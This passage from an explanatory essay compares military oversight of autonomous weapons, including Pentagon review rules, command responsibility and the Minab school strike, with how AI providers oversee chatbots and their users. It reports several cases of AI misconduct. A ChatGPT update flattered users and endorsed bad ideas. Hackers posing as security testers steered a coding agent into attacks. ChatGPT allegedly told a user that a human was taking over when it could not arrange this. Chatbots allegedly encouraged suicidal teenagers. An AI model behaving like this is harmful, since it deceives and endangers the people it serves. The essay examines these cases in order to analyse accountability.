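| **Testing** | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have covered realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do |
| **Law** | Lawyers have done a preliminary review | Lawyers have done a full review |

The first group of officials also checks that the munition will finish its attacks within the time and area its users intend. If it can't, it must stop or get an operator's input before continuing. Someone therefore has to decide in advance what the Army's munition will do if the hour runs out and no radar has switched on.

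Testers look for unanticipated behaviour and check that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it does something unintended. The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still achieving the mission, so a weapon that never fires would not meet the standard.

Once units have the munition, commanders must use it in line with its design, testing, approval and operator training, and must follow the legal and safety rules that bind everyone who uses such weapons. If engineers later adapt it to attack vehicles as well as radars, that change would probably require both senior reviews again. New software must also be tested to make sure it hasn't weakened a safety feature.

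A company that sold a chatbot on these terms would have to start again whenever its customers found a substantially different use for it. The company would also have to find out about the new use, whereas an army would already know because it gave the orders.

### What outsiders know about the reviews

When there is an urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews. The officials who may request a waiver are the ones who would otherwise carry out the reviews. A waiver does not remove the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, in AGORA's online collection of AI laws, also requires the department to tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days, giving the reason, the weapon and the expected duration.

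There is no public evidence that the senior reviews have stopped a bad weapon or improved a mediocre one. According to Michael Horowitz, a co-author of the aircraft-recognition experiments who ran the Pentagon office that handles the reviews, no part of the department had ever triggered the full process before the 2023 revision (FedScoop, *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*). After the revision, a spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, and DefenseScoop (2026) found that the department still disclosed little.

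The prospect of review may have deterred people from submitting weak proposals. The exemptions may also have been wide enough for everything the services wanted. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that some weapons can operate with full autonomy but count as semi-autonomous because doctrine and policy tell soldiers to use them that way. A new order could remove the human decision from the use of such a weapon without any change to the hardware. The directive forbids commanders to make that switch without approval, but an outsider could not check whether they had complied.

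There may also be too few staff to do the checking. An audit by Congress's watchdog found that the Pentagon's AI oversight office was 70% understaffed and that nearly half of its plan for responsible AI was unfinished, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026). The main coordinating council had not met for months.

### Orders and the people who answer for them

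After the munition is approved and issued to a unit, rules of engagement govern its use. These are orders from higher command about where, when and against whom a force may use its weapons, and they are often stricter than the law. A general could ban launches within ten kilometres of a civilian airport, or let only senior officers authorise them, and could tighten the rule overnight after an accident.

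Military justice enforces these orders. A soldier who disobeys one may go to prison, even if the act would otherwise have been lawful, whereas an office worker who ignores company policy may lose a job. Under American military law, violating a lawful general order carries up to two years' confinement. Soldiers can't avoid this by resigning mid-operation. They also have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders, so following orders is not a complete defence.

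Commanders can be criminally liable for what their subordinates do as well as for their own orders. To convict a military commander on this basis under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, prosecutors must prove that:

- people under the commander committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction, such as deliberately attacking civilians;
- the commander had effective command or authority over them, and effective control;
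- the commander knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that they were committing the crime or about to commit it;
- the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress it, or to refer it to the authorities;
- the crime resulted from the commander's failure to control them properly.

The United States and Israel have not joined the court, but customary law contains a similar doctrine. The Yugoslav war crimes tribunal applied that doctrine without the last element.

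This doctrine is hard to apply to autonomous weapons because it assumes a subordinate who commits a crime. If the radar-hunting munition kills an airport's night staff because of a software fault, the munition can't have committed a crime, and an operator who followed every procedure probably didn't either. The commander then has no subordinate's crime to answer for. A prosecutor could still examine the commander's decision to launch, but would have to prove the commander's own guilt, which is much harder if the tests gave no warning of the fault.

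Kate Devitt, an Australian researcher on military ethics, proposed one way to close this gap in *Meaningful Human Command* (2023). Devitt based the proposal on advance directives, in which patients record the treatment they would accept if they could no longer decide for themselves. A commander would specify in advance what an autonomous weapon may do when events move too quickly for a person to follow or too slowly for anyone to keep paying attention. The commander would be responsible for whatever the weapon did under that authority.

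Devitt's proposal distinguishes "command" from "control", since a commander who sends out a patrol doesn't steer it. One weakness, which it shares with the medical version, is that people write directives before they know what will happen. Norway's objection in Geneva, that a judgement made before activation isn't always enough, also applies here.

Someone who gives a software agent its instructions before going to bed does something similar to Devitt's commander. But the commander has a superior who can reject the document, a legal adviser who has read it, and an operator trained to carry it out, while the agent's user usually has none of these.

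### What changed in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in national security. It gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December. It may have issued one privately, because the law requires it to notify Congress's defense committees of changes, but not the public. The 2023 directive is therefore the latest public version.

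The memorandum only hints at what a new version might require. It calls for AI systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A human on the loop could satisfy that definition without approving any individual attack. The memorandum, which Nguyen and Horowitz assess at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, makes the chain of command accountable for the use of AI and gives no role to an outside regulator.

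Horowitz, who helped write the previous administration's policies, told the news site Breaking Defense that there was "a lot more continuity here than change". Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's AI centre, thought the deadline was tight. In a letter, the Office of Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the department would protect civilians in countries that host American forces, and how it would keep enemies from tricking autonomous weapons into hitting American or allied troops.

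The most important decision in any update to the directive may be what it covers. In *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies argue that people still picture an autonomous weapon as a drone or missile, although the software that directs the drones may soon select targets by itself. They would apply the directive to any software that can select and engage targets once activated. The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill would also broaden the directive, extending it to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

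The two proposals differ in how they treat software that only recommends targets to an officer. Bondar and Mande's definition would exclude it, however quickly the officer approved the targets, but a rule on mission planning could cover it.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft, approved in June by 18 votes to 9, would put much of the directive into law. It would also spell out what "appropriate levels of human judgment" involves, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) explains. Under the draft, operators must be able to supervise a system, receive enough data to monitor it, and intervene, stop it or take manual control. The system must record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and the military must collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft would also ban the use of autonomy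 or AI in a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not in choosing nuclear targets.

These provisions leave less room for interpretation than the directive does, and the target records would give investigators evidence to examine. But the committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and its main safeguard is realistic testing by an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds. One expert quoted by the Small Wars Journal (2026) called the provision a step forward but warned that, without ways to hold people accountable, it might preserve only the appearance of human control.

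The two chambers have yet to agree on a text. In mid-November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still referred to the measure by its Senate bill number, which suggests it had not become law.

The Pentagon is reorganising the people who would have to apply these rules. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the services' scattered drone programmes. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and that the command is to begin operating by 1 October. Fully establishing the command requires legislation, but according to the memo Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't act.

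The Senate committee's bill would permit a similar command with some authority over testing and limited authority to buy, a committee staffer told Breaking Defense (2026). A single headquarters could ground a faulty drone across the whole military, which is harder when each service runs its own programme. But the people who most want a weapon in service would also do some of the testing, so the independent testing office would matter more, and its budget is shrinking.

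### From provider to user

In general-purpose AI, contracts take the place of a chain of command. A provider sells access to a deployer, such as a bank, under terms that forbid certain uses. The bank then writes rules for its staff or customers. A person who uses a chatbot directly accepts the provider's terms, usually without reading them.

A developer's usage terms can even require human oversight. The version of Anthropic's usage policy that took effect in September 2025 required a qualified professional to review certain advice before it reached consumers, in fields such as law, healthcare and insurance. An army can send an inspector to see whether a unit follows an order like that. Anthropic can see the text its model produced, but it cannot directly check whether the professional read it.

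A provider that runs the model on its own computers nevertheless has powers that a general lacks. Most of them disappear if it releases the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, for anyone to download:

| Power | Armed force over its own units | Provider running its own model | Maker of a model with downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Choose who has it** | Issues weapons to trained units | Refuses customers and bans accounts | None after release |
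| **See how people use it** | Reports and inspections | Logs and automatic scans, unless a contract rules them out | None |
| **Block a use** | Orders | Filters that act before the answer appears | Training that users can undo |
| **Change or withdraw it** | Recalls it unit by unit | Does so for everyone at once | Stops offering new copies |
| **Punish misuse** | Demotion, discharge or prison | Ends the contract or sues | Sues under the licence |

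In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their bad ideas. The company began withdrawing the update within days, and hundreds of millions of people got the earlier version back without doing anything, whereas no armed force can change how all its soldiers behave in a week.

Monitoring is slower against people who disguise what they are doing. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent against about thirty organisations, after telling the agent that they were running legitimate security tests. The company noticed the activity in September and banned accounts as it traced them over the next ten days, but the hackers had already broken into a few of their targets. A ban was the most the company could impose by itself, and hackers can open new accounts under other names or move to a different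 model.

A licence also doesn't help much once people have the weights. Meta's terms for its Llama models forbade military use, but Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to China's army had adapted an early version for military intelligence. Meta called this unauthorised but had no way to disable their copy.

Downloadable models are also close to the best ones. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models on benchmarks as of 3 December. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. If providers block a dangerous use today, people determined to pursue it may need to wait only months for a downloadable model that is good enough.

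Some control remains even when a model's weights can be downloaded. The largest models need servers that few individuals can afford, so many people use them through hosting companies, which can filter requests and ban accounts much as a provider does. But control then rests with many hosts rather than one maker, so a customer turned away by one host can try another.

### Armies that depend on companies

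The contrast between a state that commands and a company that sells is oversimplified. Around 200 million people live in areas that armed groups control or contest, by recent ICRC estimates, even though sociologists often define the state by its monopoly on the legitimate use of force. States don't have a monopoly on military technology either. According to CSIS, Ukraine's battlefield software, Delta, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in the Donbas. It now combines drone and commercial satellite feeds with sightings that civilians report through a chatbot.

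Rich militaries also depend on private suppliers, and NSPM-11 shows that this worries the American government. Under the memorandum, agencies must ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system the military relies on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, with exceptions of up to a year. The Arms Control Association reports that Hegseth had already told the department in January to make suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, and Anthropic's refusal to drop its own limits led to an open dispute with the Pentagon.

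The government is asking providers to give up the power to change a hosted model without approval, the power that makes these models easiest to oversee in civilian life. A provider that finds a dangerous fault in a chatbot can replace the model for everybody the same day. On a military system, it would need the government's approval for a material change. This makes sense for an army that can't have its targeting software disappear during a battle, but it may also keep a known fault in use for longer.

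Bondar and Mande go further and want the military to own the software that coordinates its drones, though companies would still build it. They argue that a private company should not hold this capability, just as it should not hold the nuclear arsenal. Ownership would protect the military from a chief executive's change of mind, but it would not give officers the technical knowledge to find a fault that the company's engineers had missed.

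Military discipline is also less reliable than it looks on paper. Soldiers break rules of engagement, and commanders sometimes ignore the violations. Even perfect discipline guarantees only that people carry out orders, including bad ones. If Yuval Abraham's sources were right about how many civilian deaths the Israeli army accepted per strike, soldiers throughout the force applied that decision by obeying orders. Under a permissive order, an officer who follows the rules closely may do more harm than one who hesitates.

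AI providers face pressure from their customers. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users were attached to GPT-4o and complained, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. OpenAI was technically able to withdraw the model from everyone, but it could not ignore paying users. A provider may well lose customers if its filters refuse too many harmless requests, whereas a general who imposes strict rules does not lose soldiers to a rival army with looser ones. Some of this commercial pressure is useful, since the filters may really be too strict, and banks and hospitals also pay for reliability, but customers have little reason to complain about harm to other people.

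The military ethicist Jovana Davidovic told the Small Wars Journal that as systems do more by themselves, the results depend more on their developers' choices. When an AI agent works overnight, the provider's choice of which commands need permission may affect the results more than anything the user does.

Legislators who wanted to make providers answer for those choices might look to command responsibility. The Rome Statute already extends a version of it to civilian superiors, who could include company managers, but only for crimes by people under their effective authority and control, and customers are not. A provider may still know about a customer's plans and be able to stop them, and commanders who fail to act are blamed because they had that same knowledge and ability. A law could make providers liable on those two grounds without treating them as commanders.

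The difficulty would be deciding what a provider must know to be liable. Liability only for what it knew would give it a reason not to look, while liability for what it should have known would give it a reason to scan everybody's conversations, including those of the many people who have done nothing illegal but want to keep things private from a company. Soldiers accept that their superiors may inspect their work, but few people who ask a chatbot about an illness or a marriage have agreed to similar inspection. The maker of a downloadable model could not meet either standard once the weights were released, so a legislator would have to impose any such duty before release or place it on the hosts.

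## Trained operators and ordinary users

Armed forces choose and train the people who operate their weapons. The US Army, for example, selects fire-control operators for its Patriot air-defence batteries partly by aptitude test, and gives them about twenty weeks of specialist training after basic training. They learn one system, practise on simulated attacks and must pass evaluations. They are paid to watch the screen, an officer supervises them, and the people most likely to die from a mistake are usually in the aircraft they are tracking.

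A chatbot user can start within a minute and needs no training. The user decides what to use the system for, is often the only person who sees the answer, and may be the person it harms.

Military training has limits too. In March 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British inquiry found that the battery's crew had completed their training, but that the course focused on generic threats and covered false alarms too little. An army can add a lesson on false alarms because it knows what its crews will use the system for, but nobody could write such a course for everything people ask a chatbot.

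### Who uses it, and for what

More than a billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Most figures on what people do with chatbots come from the companies that make them, which use software to sort conversations into categories. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) did this for individual accounts, so it leaves out most use that employers pay for. An independent study with the same title (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) used chat histories provided by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Anthropic (2026) has published figures for Claude, and *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) covers Microsoft's chatbot for office staff.

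| Product and period | People in the data | Use outside work |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, July 2025 | Holders of individual accounts | More than 70% of messages |
| ChatGPT, December 2022 to February 2026 | Paid online workers in four countries | 55–64% of conversations personal, plus coursework |
| Claude, February 2026 | Users of Claude.ai | 42% of conversations personal, 12% coursework |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat | Office staff | A little over 2% of prompts informal or for entertainment |

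The ChatGPT figure from 2025 is probably still about right, since OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that the balance between work and other use followed past trends. Everyone in the four-country study did paid tasks online, and two-thirds were men, so the results may not hold for those countries as a whole.

None of these studies counts the conversations that a professional oversees. The share of conversations that are for work gives a rough upper limit, which is under 30% for individual ChatGPT accounts. The true figure is probably far lower, because an office worker polishing an email has no more training in overseeing AI than someone at home.

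The conversations that would benefit most from a trained person are usually private. In June, Anthropic (2026) reported that 11% of Claude conversations produced guidance, and that more than 80% of those were personal. At weekends, users shift from business letters and slides towards emotional support, medical questions and investment advice. Requests for advice about sleep peak at around five in the morning, when few doctors are available. More than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about healthcare, according to OpenAI figures reported in Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says*.

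Relationships and personal reflection accounted for only about 1.9% of ChatGPT messages in mid-2025, but that was nearly 50 million of the 2.5 billion messages sent each day. The share may have grown since. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that conversations in which people mainly express themselves, without asking for information or setting a task, rose from a few per cent to roughly a fifth or more in every country they studied. That category includes play as well as distress.

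### Operator, overseer and victim

In an armed force, one person operates the system, another checks the work, and someone else is harmed if both are wrong. A chatbot user at home may fill all three roles, which is an advantage for many purposes. Users know what they wanted and notice when a recipe fails. Adults may also take risks with their own affairs that an officer may not take with the life of a civilian near a target, so a healthy adult needs no one's approval to follow a punishing marathon plan.

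Relying on users to check an AI's replies fails when the reason they need help also makes the help hard to judge. For example, a person in despair may find the most hopeless reply the most convincing. A commander can replace an exhausted operator, but nobody takes over from a user who has been talking to a chatbot until four in the morning.

When a landlord asks a chatbot to rank tenants, the risk falls on people other than the user, as it does in weapons targeting. A rule about training or supervising the operator makes more sense in such cases.

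### Who could have stepped in at Character.AI

Character.AI is an app on which people chat with invented characters or create their own. In October 2026 a group of state attorneys general told a bankruptcy court that the app had more than 20 million monthly users. They also said that people had opened 21.6 million American accounts by March 2025, and that the users of more than 2.1 million of these gave an age under 18 (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026).

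Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, alleged in a lawsuit that the platform was responsible for the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She said a chatbot drew him into an emotionally dependent and sexually exploitative relationship and encouraged his suicidal thoughts. A federal judge allowed the lawsuit to proceed in 2025. Other families alleged that the app had given their children sexual content or encouraged self-harm, suicide or violence. The company agreed in early 2026 to settle five cases, including Garcia's, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a CNN report. Because of the settlements, no jury will decide whether the chatbots caused harm in those cases.

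According to the complaint by Sewell's mother, his parents saw him withdraw, took away his phone and sent him to a therapist, who did not know about the chatbot. In March 2025 the company began offering parents a weekly email showing how long a teenager had spent on the app and with which characters. The email did not include the conversations, and the teenager had to set it up. A parent who learns that a child spends four hours a day with one character may know enough to start asking questions. Letting parents read the conversations would tell them more, but it would also expose a girl who asks a chatbot for advice because her father hits her.

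The company's staff could not have watched every conversation either. It had about 70 employees in 2025, or roughly one for every 290,000 monthly users. They could have reviewed only the conversations that users reported or software flagged.

Software did flag some users. The records in the bankruptcy sale include risk scores that Character.AI gave to people it had flagged, according to *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), from the Illinois Attorney General's Office. But a score protects a user only if it leads to some action, and two lawsuits against OpenAI concern what happened after users showed signs of risk. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, alleged in 2025 that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm before he died by suicide, and that nobody intervened. OpenAI denied responsibility,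 saying that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had bypassed its safeguards. The parents of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old Texan, alleged that ChatGPT told him in his last conversation that a trained human was taking over, although it had no way to arrange this.

In a Patriot battery, an alarm goes to someone on duty who knows the procedure and can stop the launch. A chatbot provider could organise something similar for the conversations its software flags as most dangerous. It would need reviewers with crisis training who work at night, speak the user's language and have the authority to end a role-play or call for help. OpenAI introduced a version of this for teenagers in September 2025. Trained staff review conversations flagged by its software, and the company alerts parents to signs of acute distress. The system works only for families who have linked their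 accounts.

Character.AI went further, announcing in October 2025 that users under 18 would lose open-ended conversations and could make only things like stories and videos. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) reports that the company called its steps "more conservative than our peers" in many respects. The states objected that the block works only on users the company correctly identifies as minors. They said the company had lacked adequate age checks from 2022 through 2025, and that the block "could be rolled back at any time, including by a purchaser".

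The states' own conditions for a buyer mostly concern design. The states want age checks that don't rely only on a declared birthdate, limits on minors' open-ended chats, safeguards for users in crisis, and no characters posing as therapists, doctors or lawyers. A buyer could meet all of these conditions without having a person approve messages.

### What it would cost to watch everyone

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, citing high costs and potential liabilities from lawsuits, and its users' conversations became one of the assets it could sell. In November, 42 attorneys general objected that a buyer would not have to follow the company's privacy policies or honour requests to delete data. According to the Illinois Attorney General's Office, the chats include what people told "therapist" and "physician" characters about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts.

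*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says the winning bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, will keep the platform running. User data will be transferred so that people can keep their accounts, but the accounts of under-18s will not be transferred. A court hearing on the sale is due on 7 and 8 December. If the company relies on the ages users gave, the chats of a 15-year-old who claimed to be 19 will go to the buyer with the adults' chats.

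The risk scores show how oversight can itself put users at risk. To look for users in danger, a provider has to make a list of vulnerable people, which another company may later own.

Chatbot users may write about an affair or a plan to leave a violent husband, and unlike soldiers, they have not taken a job that gives anyone a reason to read what they write. People also ask fewer questions when they think somebody is watching. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the 2013 revelations about American surveillance. A teenager who stops asking a chatbot about self-harm may talk to a person instead, or may not talk to anyone.

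Even a narrow form of review would expose many people's private conversations. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is 1.2 million people a week out of 800 million users. If software caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 0.5% of everyone else, it would flag about 5.1 million people a week, about four million of them wrongly. At fifteen minutes each, reviewing them would take about 32,000 full-time reviewers, which a very large company could perhaps afford. But every week, strangers would read the private conversations of the four million people flagged by mistake, for no benefit.

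Software can also study conversations without anyone reading them. OpenAI (2026) does this for its usage statistics, removing identifying details and publishing only totals for large groups. This protects users, but nobody can use the statistics to help the person who wrote a particular message. OpenAI excludes users with a declared age under 18, so the statistics miss most of the age group at the centre of the Character.AI lawsuits.

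It would be less intrusive for the software to respond first, by dropping a role-play or showing a local helpline. A person would see the conversation only if the user agreed or the danger seemed immediate. Adults could also name a friend in advance whom the provider may contact. This resembles the medical directives on which Kate Devitt modelled a commander's advance orders, and the user would consent by naming the friend, as a volunteer soldier does by enlisting. It would not help people who have nobody to name.

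### Literacy, professionals and safe defaults

European law is meant to supply some of the missing training. Article 4 of the EU AI Act requires providers and deployers to take measures on AI literacy, roughly the knowledge people need to use AI sensibly and recognise its risks. A November 2025 proposal would have replaced this duty with encouragement, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*. The final amendment, which Digital Policy Alert records as in force since 27 July 2026, softened the duty but kept it. According to AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026), companies must support the AI literacy of their employees and others who act on their behalf, but they don't have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level.

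The duty therefore covers a bank clerk who uses a chatbot at work, but not the same clerk at home or the clerk's daughter. Even at work, the duty is much weaker than military certification, which tests a particular person on a particular system. A little general knowledge may not help either. In Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment, it seemed to make people overconfident in the machine.

Hospitals, banks and other professional deployers look much more like armed forces. A hospital can restrict a model to summarising patients' notes, train the staff who use it, audit their work and withdraw the tool from a ward that misuses it. Staff expect some supervision, though privacy law limits how closely an employer may watch them. The person at risk is the patient, to whom the doctor already owes a duty of care.

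The low share of informal prompts in Microsoft's data suggests that people mostly use a workplace tool for work. But a doctor's long medical training may include very little about how a particular model fails. A nurse can also open a personal chatbot on a phone, where none of the hospital's arrangements apply.

People who use AI without an employer's support need protection that works even if they have read nothing about AI. Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Like Character.AI's block, this rule only works if the operator knows who is a minor. To find out, the operator has to check adults too, using identity documents,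 face scans or guesses from how people write, all of which reduce adults' privacy.

Defaults also need testing in the conditions where people depend on them. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and could weaken in long ones, but a person in crisis may keep talking for hours. Before release, testers can simulate long conversations with a distressed 15-year-old and check whether the safeguards hold. They would have to do this in many languages, because more than half of ChatGPT's active users mainly use a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). Any helpline number the system gives also has to work where the user lives.

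Cautious defaults also get in the way of people who don't need them. A chatbot may refuse to write a murderer's monologue for a novelist or to talk about death with a widow. Providers could lock the settings for minors and let adults loosen most of them. But some adults in danger would probably loosen them as readily as many programmers switched off Claude Code's permission requests.

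## What happens after harm

Trained operators and cautious defaults reduce harm but cannot prevent all of it. When a strike kills the wrong people or a chatbot gives dangerous advice, somebody has to notice, trace the cause and do something for the victims. Armed forces have a set procedure for this. Companies that make general-purpose AI have a newer one with large gaps, but the people they harm can usually sue.

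### After a strike

Suppose the night strike on the warehouse kills the baker and two relatives who, unknown to the planners, were asleep upstairs. The American military would first assess the damage, but its analysts would mainly be looking for burnt shells, and an image from above doesn't show people under a collapsed roof. A civilian-casualty review usually starts only when someone, such as a pilot, aid group or journalist, reports deaths. Staff then compare the report with the record of strikes and decide whether an American attack more likely than not killed civilians.

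If a strike harmed civilians, a commander can appoint an officer to investigate and recommend action. Discipline ranges from a reprimand to a court martial. The commander may also offer money to the victims' families, which American law treats as a gesture of sympathy, not an admission of fault. Congress has authorised up to $3 million a year for such payments worldwide.

Many deaths never enter this sequence. For *The Uncounted* (2017), the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq and found that one strike in five had killed civilians, about 31 times the rate the American-led coalition acknowledged. Khan later obtained more than 1,300 of the military's own casualty assessments. None recorded a finding of wrongdoing or disciplinary action, and fewer than a dozen families had received payments.

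The investigators also work for the organisation they are investigating. In August 2021 an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul, seven of them children, and America's top general called the strike "righteous". The Pentagon admitted the mistake only after *The New York Times* had reconstructed the victims' day from security camera footage. An Air Force review found no violation of the law, and nobody was punished. A full report may reveal how analysts find their targets, which justifies removing passages from it but not letting a command judge its own strike.

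Victims abroad can rarely take their case to an American court. The law that lets people sue the government for negligence doesn't cover wartime combat or injuries suffered in other countries. Judges also avoid reviewing decisions to attack. After the United States bombed a Sudanese medicine factory in 1998, the factory's owners sued, and in 2010 an appeals court dismissed the case as a political question.

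### The school at Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in the south of the country. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) gives the local prosecutor's final count of 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Of the dead pupils, 73 were boys, although early reports called it a girls' school.

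Higher totals still circulate. Iran's ambassador to the United Nations gave the figure of 175, according to The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026). In March, the chair of the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran spoke of more than 168 (UN News, 2026). The prosecutor's count is later and itemised, so it is probably the best available, though it comes from a government at war with the United States. Bloomberg counted at least 123 children. The difference may be three pupils whose remains searchers never found.

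The missiles were almost certainly American. Iran has no Tomahawks, and The Washington Post (2026) confirmed in March that a preliminary military inquiry pointed to the United States. President Trump had at first blamed Iran. The same inquiry suggested that the military did not intend to hit a school, according to CBS News' *House Democrats file articles of impeachment against Hegseth*.

The broad cause is also fairly clear. The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A person familiar with the inquiry said in WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, used coordinates based on outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. By 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base, and a 2018 satellite image showed painted walls and a football pitch.

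Anonymous officials told Bloomberg for a September investigation that one analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system with no connection to the main intelligence database. Erfan (2026) summarises the investigation in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. When asked about faults in its databases, the agency pointed to the thorough work of its analysts, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

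A more serious allegation is that officials knew the data might be wrong. Three sources told CNN that the software for preparing targets had repeatedly warned users to re-check old intelligence, and that officials ignored the warnings for "expediency" (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). If that is true, the strike resulted from a decision to skip a check as well as from a bad record.

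American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had already cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and that nobody from the team reviewed the site. One person reviewing 1,000 targets in an eight-hour shift would have had 29 seconds for each, while a team of ten sharing the work would have had nearly five minutes. Planners may have prepared many of the targets well before the war, so these figures illustrate the strain on the team rather than the time anyone spent on a target.

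Accounts of AI's role in the school strike differ. In March, sources told Semafor that people were at fault (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). In September, officials told Bloomberg that overreliance on the Maven targeting software had contributed. Maven combined intelligence and suggested which unit should strike a target and with what munitions, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence about Minab, but it didn't.

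The two accounts are compatible. People left a wrong entry in a database, and others assumed that software would catch it. None of this reporting shows that an AI system chose the school, so Erfan's headline goes further than the evidence. Palantir, which makes Maven, said it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company has since added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. Palantir may be right about the data, but the new feature suggests that such a check was feasible.

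The official inquiry has been slow. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school's site had been struck. According to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent, investigators gave Central Command their findings in April, and an official said the command needed more time because the failures went back years. CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) also reported that leaders had not ordered the intelligence review that normally follows such an error. One official said Central Command had "locked down the investigation".

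In July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its investigation into the school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff the report would stay private until after the midterm elections on 3 November, although it had been nearly complete for months. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the report by early December, or to have announced any discipline or payments. If it spent all the money authorised for sympathy payments in a year on Minab, the families would receive about $19,000 for each person killed.

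Outsiders have reached legal conclusions without the report. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using such old intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Crust News reports that in September the UN mission went further and found "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States had committed a war crime. The mission said the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department said the mission's report was not credible.

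These are different charges, because a state can break the rule on precautions through carelessness, while a war crime requires a guilty state of mind. Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough, and the mission concluded that it was. "Reasonable grounds" is also a lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and no court has examined the case. Command responsibility would not settle the matter either, because it requires a subordinate to have committed a crime.

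### After a bad answer

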